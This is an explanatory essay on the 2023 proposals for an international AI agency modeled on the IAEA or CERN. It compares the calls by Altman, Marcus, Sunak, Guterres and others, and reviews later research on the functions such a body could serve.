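# The 2023 Proposals for an International AI Agency Modeled on the IAEA or CERN

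## The two models and the events of 2023

In 2023 the heads of AI companies, politicians, academics and the Secretary-General of the United Nations called for a new international body to deal with artificial intelligence. Many of them cited an existing organization as a model. Some named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna that promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material. Others named CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, a physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states jointly fund and govern. Three years later, no AI equivalent of either exists. Governments have instead held summits, opened dialogues and set up advisory bodies, which assess and recommend but cannot inspect, license or bind anyone.

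The IAEA and CERN do different jobs, though the two comparisons are easy to confuse because both organizations date from the 1950s and have names that refer to the atom. Nabil pointed out at the time, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, was backing something like CERN, while Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was backing something like the IAEA, and that the two would differ fundamentally in design and function.

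### How AI became urgent politics

Governments had discussed AI for years before 2023, mostly focusing on ethical principles and autonomous weapons. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, less than four months later. Soon afterwards, the people building such systems began to warn publicly that later versions might be catastrophically dangerous. They were worried about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. Only a few companies could build these systems, because training one takes an enormous amount of computing power, or "compute", which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

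The main events ran as follows.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on a large language model.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly more capable model.
- 22 March: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4.
- 1 May: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI.
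- 16 May: Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new national agency should license large AI models.
- 22 May: Altman and two OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international agency on the lines of the IAEA.
- 30 May: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
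- 7 June: The British government announced that it would host a summit on AI safety.
- 12 June: António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that he was open to an AI agency modeled on the IAEA.
- 18 July: The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI.
- 26 October: Guterres launched a High-Level Advisory Body on AI.
- 30 October: US President Joe Biden ordered developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations, an early compute threshold (an amount of training compute above which a rule applies).
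- 1–2 November: At the summit, held at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risk; the United States and China were both among them.
- 9 December: Negotiators for the European Union reached a political agreement on its AI Act.

The alarm was about systems that nobody had built yet. Quartz reported that Altman and his colleagues, in OpenAI's post that May, rated the risks of existing models as "commensurate with other Internet technologies" and thought society could probably manage them. They wanted the international agency for "superintelligent" AI, which would be more powerful than any technology so far. The open letter similarly objected to systems beyond GPT-4. Governments therefore had to judge a forecast in a year when the public was paying unusual attention.

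For a while it looked as if governments might act on the proposals. *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order*, Siegele's article in *The Economist*'s preview of 2024, said governments were expected to decide that year what kind of global body they wanted for AI. It listed the IAEA and CERN among the preferred templates, along with the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air traffic.

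### What the IAEA does

The IAEA had 182 member states as of 24 November 2026, counted from its table *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026). Its main policy-making body, the General Conference, meets every September. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* reports that a smaller, 35-country Board of Governors meets five times a year and that the agency has about 2,500 staff. Only some of them are inspectors, because much of the agency's work is unrelated to inspection.

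Much of the IAEA's work is promoting peaceful uses of nuclear energy. It trains specialists, transfers nuclear technology and helps poorer countries use radiation in cancer treatment, farming and water management. Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026) reports that Director General Rafael Grossi, opening the 2026 General Conference, called this help indispensable if everybody was to benefit from nuclear technology. Such assistance is a large part of the reason to be a member for a country that has no reactors and does not want nuclear weapons.

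The agency also writes safety standards for reactors, radiation sources and waste. These bind its own operations and the projects it assists, but are otherwise advisory, and each government decides whether to write them into national law. The agency does not license reactors and cannot order one to shut down. In a report to the 2025 General Conference, the IAEA (2025) described responsibility for nuclear security, which means guarding material against theft and sabotage, as resting "entirely" with each state, with help from the agency on request.

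People in AI were most attracted to the IAEA's safeguards, the measures it uses to check that states do not divert declared nuclear material to weapons or hide undeclared material. Safeguards are a form of verification, which means any method by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Article III.A.5 of the agency's Statute, as set out in the IAEA's safeguards rules, authorizes it to "establish and administer safeguards". Inspectors also need a separate agreement with each state, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its members without nuclear weapons to conclude one. This requirement applies whether or not a country belongs to the IAEA, so more states are under safeguards than are members of the agency.

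In 2025 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states (sources differ by one or two) and made nearly 3,000 verification visits to more than 1,400 sites, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a news report on the agency's annual safeguards statement. Between visits that year, the agency relied on nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 verified seals and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

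The agency's conclusions about each state depend on what that state has signed. Most states have a comprehensive agreement, which covers all their nuclear material, and 138 of them have added a protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. El Balad reported that the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of those 138. For the other 63, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still assessing whether those states had anything undeclared.

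The five countries that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) accept safeguards voluntarily, unlike the treaty's other members. The agency's conclusions about them cover only material at selected facilities, and it does not inspect their arsenals. This matters for the AI comparison because the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. An AI inspectorate on the same terms would inspect those two countries less strictly than countries that have no frontier systems.

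Inspectors also need the state's permission to enter and conditions safe enough for them to go. North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974 and left in 1994. In a June 2026 statement to the Board, the IAEA (2026) said it had stopped all field verification in Iran that February. In such cases, the agency can report what it can no longer verify, but it cannot force its way back in.

If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the matter to the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off the agency's own assistance, and the General Conference can suspend the state's membership privileges on the Board's recommendation, by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Heavier measures such as sanctions are up to the Council, where the same five nuclear powers each hold a veto. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2026/8)* (2026) shows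 this line of reporting, since the Director General addressed it to the Board and, in parallel, to the Security Council. Siegele called the IAEA a "nuclear cop", which is fair as long as one remembers that the agency can inspect and report but cannot force a state to comply.

The IAEA does all of this on a small budget. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. Verification takes €171.4 million of that, or 39 percent of the operating part. The same document puts total resources at €758.9 million, but that includes €187.6 million of activities outside the regular budget for which the agency would have to find donors. Member states rejected a proposal to raise the budget in line with prices and held it at the 2025 figure, while the agency was applying safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material.

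### What CERN does

CERN builds and runs particle accelerators and, unlike the IAEA, does no inspections. Its main accelerator is the Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres around in which physicists smash protons together and study the debris. The basic case for the organization is still that no European country could easily have paid for such a machine alone.

According to CERN's *Our Member States*, the organization has 25 member states; the newest, Slovenia, joined in 2025. The members contribute to the capital and running costs and sit on the Council, which makes all the important decisions about the organization. Each has one vote regardless of its contribution, and contributions vary widely. CERN's table of contributions for 2026 lists a total of 1,232 million Swiss francs from members, including 252 million from Germany and 2 million from Estonia. Germany, the United Kingdom,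 France and Italy together cover 58 percent of the members' total. About 44 million more comes from Cyprus, which is on its way to full membership, and from associate members such as India, Brazil and Türkiye. These contributions make up most of CERN's income.

CERN spends its money largely on the machines and covers only some of the cost of the experiments, whose detectors record the collisions. The rest comes from funding agencies in member and non-member countries, which pay for the experiments in which their own scientists take part. More than 600 institutes and universities use the facilities this way. A country can therefore be deeply involved without joining. The United States has never been a member and holds observer status for the Large Hadron Collider, while China has a cooperation agreement.

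CERN's founding convention bars it from work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, so even physicists in countries that have never contributed money can read them. That openness would be awkward for a frontier AI laboratory, whose experiments may produce systems that others could misuse. Politics also affects CERN. In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its Council suspended the observer status of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international centre near Moscow.

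CERN has no regulatory power, so it cannot tell a laboratory in California or Beijing what to build, how to test it or when to stop. It influences physics elsewhere by operating the world's most powerful particle collider and by training people.

The IAEA checks what others do, while CERN does its own research. An IAEA-style agency would set rules for advanced AI and check whether companies and governments follow them. A CERN-style laboratory would pool money, computers and staff from several states to do its own AI research.

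An inspectorate and a joint laboratory would need quite different things from governments. Inspection is fairly cheap. CERN's members pay roughly seven times as much each year for their laboratory as the IAEA spends from its operating budget on verifying nuclear material worldwide, though neither figure is an estimate of what an AI body would cost. An inspectorate mainly needs access, which must come from the countries and companies with the most to hide or lose. If one of the leading AI powers stays out, the inspectors miss the systems they most need to see. A laboratory can begin with whoever is willing to pay, as CERN did with twelve European states, but it would have no power over a company or government that went on building dangerous systems elsewhere.

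## What each caller asked for

Few of the people who called for an AI agency in 2023 said what they wanted governments to provide for it. Most of their proposals were a few paragraphs long and appeared in newspaper essays, blog posts, or answers to senators or reporters. Brevity is reasonable in an early proposal, but it means that how we read each one depends a good deal on small differences in wording.

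### March and April: the first calls

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets for training AI, started the petition *Securing Our Digital Future* (openPetition, 2023) on 29 March, a week after the open letter that asked laboratories to pause. The petition asked the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia to build a publicly funded supercomputing centre comparable to CERN "in scale and impact". The centre would have at least 100,000 accelerators, the specialized chips used to train large models. Researchers would use them to train models of GPT-4's class and publish the results as open source. Specialists in machine learning and supercomputing would run the machines, overseen by elected institutions in the participating countries.

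Christoph Schuhmann, one of LAION's founders, described the leadership slightly differently to Sifted, a news site on European start-ups. He wanted a board of AI professors, open-source researchers and people from mid-sized businesses. Politicians and scientists would elect the board, "without years of bureaucracy", and it would decide quickly who got computing time.

LAION rejected the pause. It argued that a slowdown would push AI development towards secretive companies and states, while public researchers lost the chance to examine advanced systems. Instead, it wanted the centre to include safety laboratories, with graded security levels like those of biological laboratories, where experts would study dangerous developments and design countermeasures. The plan called for publishing models, but LAION did not say who would decide that a model was too dangerous to publish. The petition collected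 3,627 signatures.

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups and co-author of the annual State of AI Report, wanted nearly the opposite. In a mid-April essay for the *Financial Times*, he asked the industry to slow its race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. He warned that what he called God-like AI could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race", according to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). He urged companies to cooperate, accept some government oversight and spend more on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He also suggested that some kinds of AI research might belong "in the hands of an intergovernmental organization". *The world's very big AI test* (Wright, 2023) reports that his reason was to remove the profit motive.

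Within three weeks, CERN had become the model for two opposed plans. LAION wanted to help universities and small firms build large models they could not otherwise afford, while Hogarth wanted to take the riskiest work away from the companies with enough money to do it.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a long-standing critic of large language models, proposed a third version. He had first called for a CERN for AI in 2017, mainly with medicine in mind. In *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance* (2023), he repeated the argument that some problems are too complex for a single laboratory and not profitable enough to interest the large companies, but applied it to safety instead of medicine.

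In April 2023, Marcus and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, published *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* in *The Economist*. They began with risks that were already visible or close: cybercrime, misinformation before the 2024 American election, and new toxins. Danger to humanity as a whole came up only as something others speculated about. They proposed a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI", a phrase Marcus quoted again soon afterwards in *Communications of the ACM*. According to The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*, they complained that governments had passed 37 regulations mentioning AI in a year, and that Italy had even banned ChatGPT, with hardly any coordination between countries.

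Marcus and Reuel offered two models without choosing between them. The IAEA has the right to inspect, while the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) advises states, which is why they called it "a softer kind of model". They wanted guidance and "buy-in" from governments, large technology companies, universities and non-profit groups. The IAEA has only states as members, so nuclear companies have no seat in the body that inspects them. Marcus and Reuel did not explain how an agency that took guidance from Google and OpenAI would stay neutral towards them.

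According to Wright, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai said the same week that AI would eventually need international treaties. He did not propose an institution in that remark.

### May: Altman in the Senate and OpenAI's post

On 16 May, Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM testified together before a US Senate subcommittee. Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) dealt mostly with OpenAI's products and safety practices. His main request was for the US government to consider licensing or registering AI models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" and to require companies to test such models, internally and externally, before release. He then asked lawmakers to consider global licensing and to examine "potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms".

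The senators explored the international question further than the written testimony did. According to the US Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Marcus told them that the world might ultimately need something like CERN, devoted to AI safety instead of high-energy physics. Senator Dick Durbin described CERN, which is a physics laboratory with no arbitration role, as "the international arbiter of nuclear research, I suppose". He then asked how anyone would give an international body the authority to regulate everybody fairly. Marcus replied that this was "probably over my pay grade", but argued that companies might cooperate because training a model is expensive and no company would want to train 190 versions to satisfy 190 countries.

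Altman then broke in to support him. He conceded that the idea sounded naive but cited the IAEA as a precedent: "We've done it before". His reasons for thinking it workable, however, had more to do with American leverage than with nuclear history. He argued that the United States could set standards that other countries would need to join, because competitive chips were scarce, their supply chain was narrow, and the country had power over the companies involved. This is a plausible way to get common standards, but Altman did not say how it would lead to an organization that could inspect American companies as readily as foreign ones.

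Six days later he, Brockman and Sutskever published a fuller version, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It is under a thousand words long but gives more detail about an inspectorate than any of the other calls.

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed that an international authority should cover "any effort above a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold". They gave no figure for either threshold. Engineers can estimate the compute for a training run before they start it, so a compute threshold can apply in advance. Applying a capability threshold requires testing an existing system or relying on a forecast of what it will be able to do. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a compute threshold, but only for reporting to the US government.

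Above the threshold, the authority would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers were meeting safety standards, restrict how widely they deployed a system, and set requirements for how securely they kept it. The list ended in "etc.", so the three did not mean it to be complete. Even so, the listed powers go beyond those of the IAEA, which cannot order a reactor to shut down, whereas OpenAI's "something like an IAEA" could have held back a product. But none of them would have let the authority forbid a training run.

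OpenAI's founders wanted companies and open-source projects working below a "significant capability threshold" to be free of licenses and audits. They worried that applying similar standards to far weaker technology would draw attention away from the systems they feared most. The agency, in their view, should concentrate on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future, and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say.

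They also suggested that companies could first voluntarily adopt some of what an agency "might one day require", and that individual countries could follow. They said the world would "eventually" need an international authority. They set no dates for these steps and no test for when to move from one to the next.

OpenAI's post, usually remembered for its comparison with the IAEA, also suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would become part of. This is closer to CERN than to the IAEA, although CERN never absorbed its competitors. Alternatively, developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grew each year, backed by the new agency. Such a limit would need a measure of capability that all the parties accepted, and OpenAI did not suggest one.

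Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued against trying to prevent superintelligence altogether, partly because this would require "something like a global surveillance regime". But an authority responsible for every effort above a threshold would also have to find undeclared efforts. To do this, they proposed tracking compute and energy use, which they thought "could go a long way". Their post left the technical question of how far to others.

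### June and July: Sunak and Guterres

Sunak was the only caller who headed a government. His proposals are the hardest to specify because most accounts of them described what Downing Street was considering. Eastern Mirror's *UK PM Rishi Sunak planning global AI watchdog* (2023), an agency report based on a story in *The Times*, described a possible authority in London modeled on the IAEA. Altman had met Sunak the week before, according to *Rishi Sunak wants to launch a global AI watchdog*, a forum post summarizing a press report. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* listed three things that Sunak would propose in Washington: an international summit, a watchdog similar to the IAEA, and an international research body under CERN's auspices. Sunak and Altman had each shown interest in both an inspectorate and some kind of joint project, so Nabil oversimplified by contrasting Sunak's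 support for a CERN model with Altman's support for an IAEA model.

In public Sunak was less specific, saying Britain was "well placed" to help develop a "global architecture for regulation" (LBC, *US looking to UK to lead the effort on AI regulation talks*). He also had a national interest in the matter, telling an audience on 12 June that Britain had to act quickly to keep its place among the world's "tech capitals" (Sunak 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*). Critics doubted that Britain had the weight to host a world regulator. Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* reported that American and EU officials had met without Britain in Sweden the month before to discuss AI safeguards.

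During the trip, the British government announced only one part of the plan, the summit. LBC's *Sunak announces UK will host AI summit ahead of talks with Biden* reports that Downing Street described it as a meeting of "like-minded countries" and that a spokesman denied this meant an alliance against China and Russia. A summit's guest list can stay vague for months, but anyone setting up an inspectorate would have to decide near the start whether China belongs.

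Guterres made two different statements about an agency, five weeks apart. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders* records the first, from a press briefing on 12 June about online disinformation. A reporter asked whether the UN should use its power to convene governments on AI. Guterres said he would be "favourable to the idea" of an agency inspired by the IAEA. Asked to expand, he said he liked the model because the IAEA is "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" and has some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He also said that only member states, not the UN Secretariat, could create such a body.

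Later in the same briefing, he said he doubted that fixed rules would work for AI because norms that governments agreed today would "probably be outdated tomorrow". He preferred a continuous process of soft law, meaning non-binding norms such as codes of conduct. He made an exception for red lines such as a ban on autonomous weapons, where states could still write international law. It is not obvious how an IAEA for AI would fit with this, since the IAEA's inspectors work from binding agreements, and nobody at the briefing asked him about it.

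On 18 July, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from "some Member States" for a new UN entity and named the IAEA, ICAO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as models. In June he had valued the IAEA partly for its regulatory functions, but his July list included the IPCC, which reviews published research for governments and makes no rules.

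The proposed entity's role had grown in the meantime. It would now help countries gain from AI, reduce its risks, gather expertise for governments that lacked it, and perhaps support joint research on AI for sustainable development. It would also "establish and administer" monitoring and governance mechanisms that states had agreed on. The IAEA's Statute uses the same verbs for safeguards, but Guterres did not say what the entity would monitor. He acknowledged three difficulties: powerful models were already available to the public, AI tools could cross borders leaving "very little trace", and private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. As a first step, he would convene an advisory board to report on the options by the end of the year. He had already mentioned plans for an advisory body in June, but his hopes for what would follow it had changed.

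### October: Hassabis and Bengio

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had signed the May statement on extinction risk, which did not propose an institution. In October he told *The Guardian* that the world should start with something like the IPCC, build towards a CERN for AI safety and perhaps one day have an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems. Unlike most of the other callers, he treated the models as stages, and he started with the one that needs the least consent from governments.

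Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern neural networks, joined Hinton and dozens of others that month in a statement on managing AI risks. According to Marcus's summary, they asked for safety review before deployment, auditing, licensing, international governance and much more money for safety research. National regulators could do most of this work, and Marcus mentions no international organization in his summary that would carry it out.

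When the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reviewed the field in March 2024, the suggestions had multiplied into "an array of global institutions". It expected several overlapping bodies to emerge rather than a single agency.

### The calls side by side

The table below breaks each call into the points a government would need to settle before negotiating. A dash marks a point the caller left open.

| Call | Function | Trigger | Powers | Members | Funding | Legal form | Next step |
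|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's petition, 29 March | Train open models and study safety | Does not apply | Decide who gets computing time | EU, US, UK, Canada, Australia | Public money, no amount | — | Public petition |
| Hogarth, mid-April | Do risky research without a profit motive | Some kinds of AI research | Take that research out of companies | Governments, unnamed | — | Intergovernmental organization | Companies slow down and cooperate |
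| Marcus and Reuel, April | Find governance and technical solutions | — | Somewhere between inspection and advice | Governments, companies, non-profits, universities | Support from the same groups, no amount | Global non-profit | Immediate start |
| Marcus, 16 May | Safety research | Does not apply | — | Global | — | — | Scientists examine models before release |
| Altman, 16 May | Set and oversee safety standards | Capability, no figure | Licensing, beginning in the US | US first, then others | — | — | US licensing |
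| OpenAI, 22 May | Inspect superintelligence efforts | Capability or compute, no figure | Inspect, audit, test, restrict deployment, set security levels | — | — | — | Voluntary steps, then national rules |
| Sunak, early June | Watchdog, plus joint research | — | — | — | — | Research under CERN's auspices; watchdog — | Summit in Britain |
| Guterres, 12 June | Expert body with some regulation | — | "Some regulatory functions" | States that choose to found it | — | Member states must create it | Advisory body |
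| Guterres, 18 July | Spread benefits, reduce risks, monitor | — | Run monitoring that states agree | Universal | — | UN entity | Advisory board, options by the end of 2023 |
| Hassabis, October | Assess, then research, perhaps audit | — | Possibly audits, one day | — | — | — | Panel like the IPCC |

Funding is the detail the calls most often omit. Eight of the ten include nothing about it, and the other two name a type of payer but no amount. The omission matters most for a laboratory. LAION asked for 100,000 top-end chips but did not say how five very unequal contributors would split the cost.

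The proposals give almost as little detail about what would trigger an inspection. Only Altman and his colleagues at OpenAI proposed a threshold, and they did not put a number on it. Without a number, a government cannot tell which of its companies, if any, would be subject to inspection.

However, every row has an entry under "next step", and almost none of these steps would have committed anyone to an agency. They included voluntary measures, national licensing, a summit and an advisory board. Each was reasonable in itself and could succeed without leading to an agency.

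No caller had both a detailed plan and the authority to carry it out. OpenAI described an inspectorate's powers most fully but had no standing to create one. Guterres could put the idea before every government but said he could not act on it. Sunak could have offered to sponsor a treaty, but the table has no entries for him under trigger, powers, members or funding. Academic papers soon began to fill some of the gaps in design, but the proposals still needed a government willing to sponsor them.

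### The dispute over the companies' motives

Some people suspected that the companies were asking for a global body to regulate future systems in order to avoid national regulation of current ones. Durbin said at the May hearing that he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Guterres said in June, after Altman had met the UN's senior managers, that it was "not clear what exactly some of them mean" by regulation. Marcus had supported Altman's licensing idea, but in slides for a later talk he asked, "Will the rubber actually meet the road?" and warned, "Beware the nightmare: regulatory capture", in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control.

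OpenAI's own post partly supports the charge, since it reserved strict international control for systems that did not yet exist and called for companies to begin complying voluntarily. Reporting on the company's lobbying strengthens the charge. In June 2023, *Time* magazine reported, based on documents from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman was touring world capitals and calling for global rules. The Act was the closest thing to binding regulation that the company faced at the time.

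Altman's Senate testimony is the best reply to the charge that OpenAI only wanted to delay regulation. He asked for licensing by the US government and said that the United States should "do things first". A company that only wanted delay would have had no reason to volunteer for that. OpenAI had also already accepted some outside scrutiny. Altman told the senators that, before releasing GPT-4, the company had let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, test whether the model could carry out certain actions autonomously. But these tests took place at OpenAI's invitation, so they fell short of inspection.

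The industry had no common plan either. SecurityWeek reported that Montgomery asked for rules on particular uses of AI and disagreed with Altman and Marcus about creating a regulator for AI in general. Several of those who wanted an international body, among them Marcus, Reuel and Guterres, had no frontier model to protect.

A different suspicion about licensing is that a leading company wants rules its smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. OpenAI's exemption for developers below the threshold partly answers this, as long as those rivals stay below it. But the two suspicions are hard to reconcile, because in one the company is avoiding national rules and in the other it is seeking them. The documents support a narrower claim, that OpenAI wanted heavy rules for future systems and light ones for its current products, and it said so openly. It did not offer a threshold figure, a date or a standing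 right of entry for inspectors, any of which would have required it to give something up in 2023.

Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Altman returned to the Senate, where he and executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave urged senators to take a hands-off approach to AI. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing "a notable shift in posture" for some of them. People who doubted Altman's sincerity in 2023 could reasonably feel vindicated, but fiercer competition and a new administration in Washington could also have led him to reverse his position even if he had been sincere.

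## Choosing what an international body should do

Most of the 2023 proposals started from an existing organization. Researchers soon began instead by listing the jobs that might need doing across borders, then asked what sort of body could do each one. This approach is more useful to a government because existing organizations each do several jobs, so "an IAEA for AI" could mean inspections, technical aid for poorer countries, or non-binding safety standards.

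### Eight functions and four bodies

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, drew up such a list in July 2023, two months after OpenAI's post. The eleven authors included Bengio, three researchers at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so some of them worked for companies that an agency would have overseen. They identified eight functions. Four concern research and access to technology:

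- Conduct or support research on AI safety.
- Build expert consensus on AI's opportunities and risks.
- Develop frontier AI.
- Distribute AI and help countries use it, through education and infrastructure as well as access.

The other four concern rules:

- Set safety norms and standards.
- Help governments and developers apply those standards.
- Monitor compliance through audits, certificates or licenses.
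- Control inputs such as chips, data and the models themselves.

Ho and colleagues then asked which functions would serve which of four goals: spreading useful technology, harmonizing regulation, making development safe, and managing rivalry between states. They marked monitoring as clearly useful only for managing rivalry, and as "maybe" useful for safe development. They reasoned that monitoring matters most when states are tempted to undercut one another's rules. If regulators simply do not know what to require of a developer, a good standard and some help in applying it would probably be more useful than an inspector.

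Their table listed existing international efforts for only three of the eight functions, and monitoring was not among them. The three were expert consensus, standards, and control of inputs, where export controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

The authors grouped the functions into four possible bodies, and conceded serious difficulties with each.

| Proposed body | Main work | Precedents | Difficulties the authors concede |
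|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess opportunities and risks | The IPCC on climate, similar panels on biodiversity and ozone | Too little research to assess; political pressure on experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO, IAEA, Financial Action Task Force | Standards lag behind AI; states may stay out; unclear which systems to cover |
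| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or build advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, the Global Fund, the IAEA's fuel bank, the Atomic Development Authority proposed after the Second World War | Could spread dangerous technology; access alone may do little for poor countries |
| AI Safety Project | Do joint research on making AI safer | CERN, the ITER fusion project | Companies may refuse access to models; developers could lose their own safety staff |

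The Financial Action Task Force sets rules against money laundering, while Gavi and the Global Fund finance vaccines and treatment in poorer countries. The IAEA's fuel bank holds uranium for member states that cannot buy reactor fuel elsewhere.

This exercise used different parts of the IAEA as precedents for two bodies, its safeguards for the Governance Organization and its fuel bank for the Collaborative. CERN was the model for a safety laboratory, while the Collaborative, which resembles a vaccine fund, would build frontier systems. LAION's proposed centre would have combined parts of the laboratory and the Collaborative.

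The IPCC's latest assessment involved 234 scientists from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, but there was little comparable research on the risks of advanced AI. The Governance Organization would need a way to attract members, so Ho and colleagues suggested giving participating countries access to AI technology or computing power. Countries could also refuse AI imports from places the organization had not certified, much as states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. Either measure would put some pressure on a country that buys its AI abroad, but it is harder to see how either would influence the United States, which already has the technology.

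Ho and colleagues did not claim that their grouping was the best or that their list was complete. They also left open whether new or existing organizations should do the work.

### Where the designers' effort went

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven models by function:

1. Scientific consensus-building.
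2. Political consensus-building and norm-setting.
3. Coordination of policy and regulation.
4. Enforcement of standards or restrictions.
5. Stabilization and emergency response.
6. International joint research.
7. Distribution of benefits or access.

Unlike Ho and colleagues' list of four bodies, this classification separates writing common rules from enforcing them. It also adds forums where governments negotiate, such as the G7, and bodies that respond after something has gone wrong.

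The proposals concentrated on enforcement and joint research, the same two functions that dominated the public calls. The review describes roughly fifteen enforcement schemes and about a dozen for joint research, but only two for emergency response. These counts are approximate because the review lists some proposals under more than one model. It places Marcus and Reuel's agency under political consensus-building and norm-setting, even though they had cited the IAEA's inspections as one of their models.

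The fifteen enforcement proposals also had little in common beyond their focus on enforcement. One group wanted a UN-backed control agency that they considered functionally equivalent to a world government. Another author would have let the Security Council authorize force in extreme cases. Other proposals were much more modest, such as a registry of advanced chips. Maas and Villalobos concluded that most proposals in the literature were "vague" about the attributes an institution would need.

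Critics had written a good deal about whether AI resembles nuclear weapons, but Maas and Villalobos found few sustained critiques of the models for joint research and hardly any of those for emergency response. Maas and Villalobos also noted that the IAEA already has an emergency procedure, under a 1986 convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents, but they had not seen anyone cite it as a model for AI.

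### Why copying an existing organization would not work

In September 2023, Hausenloy and Dennis examined the favored models one by one in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a United Nations University working paper that had not been peer reviewed. They wrote that governments could not "copy-paste" any existing institution to deal with frontier AI.

Their best argument against an IAEA for AI was that inspectors need a standard to check against. Nuclear inspectors check a state's declaration, but AI experts had not agreed on which tests would show that a model was safe, and only a few dozen leading experts were running such tests. An inspectorate founded that autumn would have had to invent its standards while recruiting from a very small pool of candidates.

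CERN exists to pool resources, but AI companies were already building frontier models without any government's help. ICAO sets common standards while respecting the authority of national regulators, but it takes about two years on average to adopt a new standard. It also deals mainly with aircraft already in operation, while some of the dangers of AI could arise during development.

Hausenloy and Dennis also objected that the IAEA and ICAO deal with states, whereas private companies lead in AI. But airlines are often private too, and national law applies ICAO's standards to them. An international body can work through governments if they are willing and able to regulate their own companies, though in 2023 this was far from certain, especially in the United States.

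An AI agency could still borrow part of the IAEA's model. One critic cited by Maas and Villalobos thought the IAEA's safeguards were a poor fit for AI but saw more promise in its advisory missions, in which outside experts assess whether a country's regulators are ready to oversee a nuclear program. Similar missions for AI could review how a government supervises its developers without examining any models.

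Hausenloy and Dennis wanted the UN to build norms and consensus and to hold off on technical regulation until it had the expertise. As a first step, they preferred a smaller version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They put the IPCC's annual budget at about $6 million, which is far less than the cost of verifying nuclear material or running CERN.

### A scientific panel first

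Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who by then ran the start-up Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the same choice that October. Their *Financial Times* article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), called for an "expert-led body" to inform governments objectively, according to Global Relay's *Global debate on AI regulation gathers pace with call for international panel*. PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Wants World to Treat AI Like Climate Change* lists the questions they wanted the body to answer, including which models existed, what they could do, who was deploying them, and where they might be in three years.

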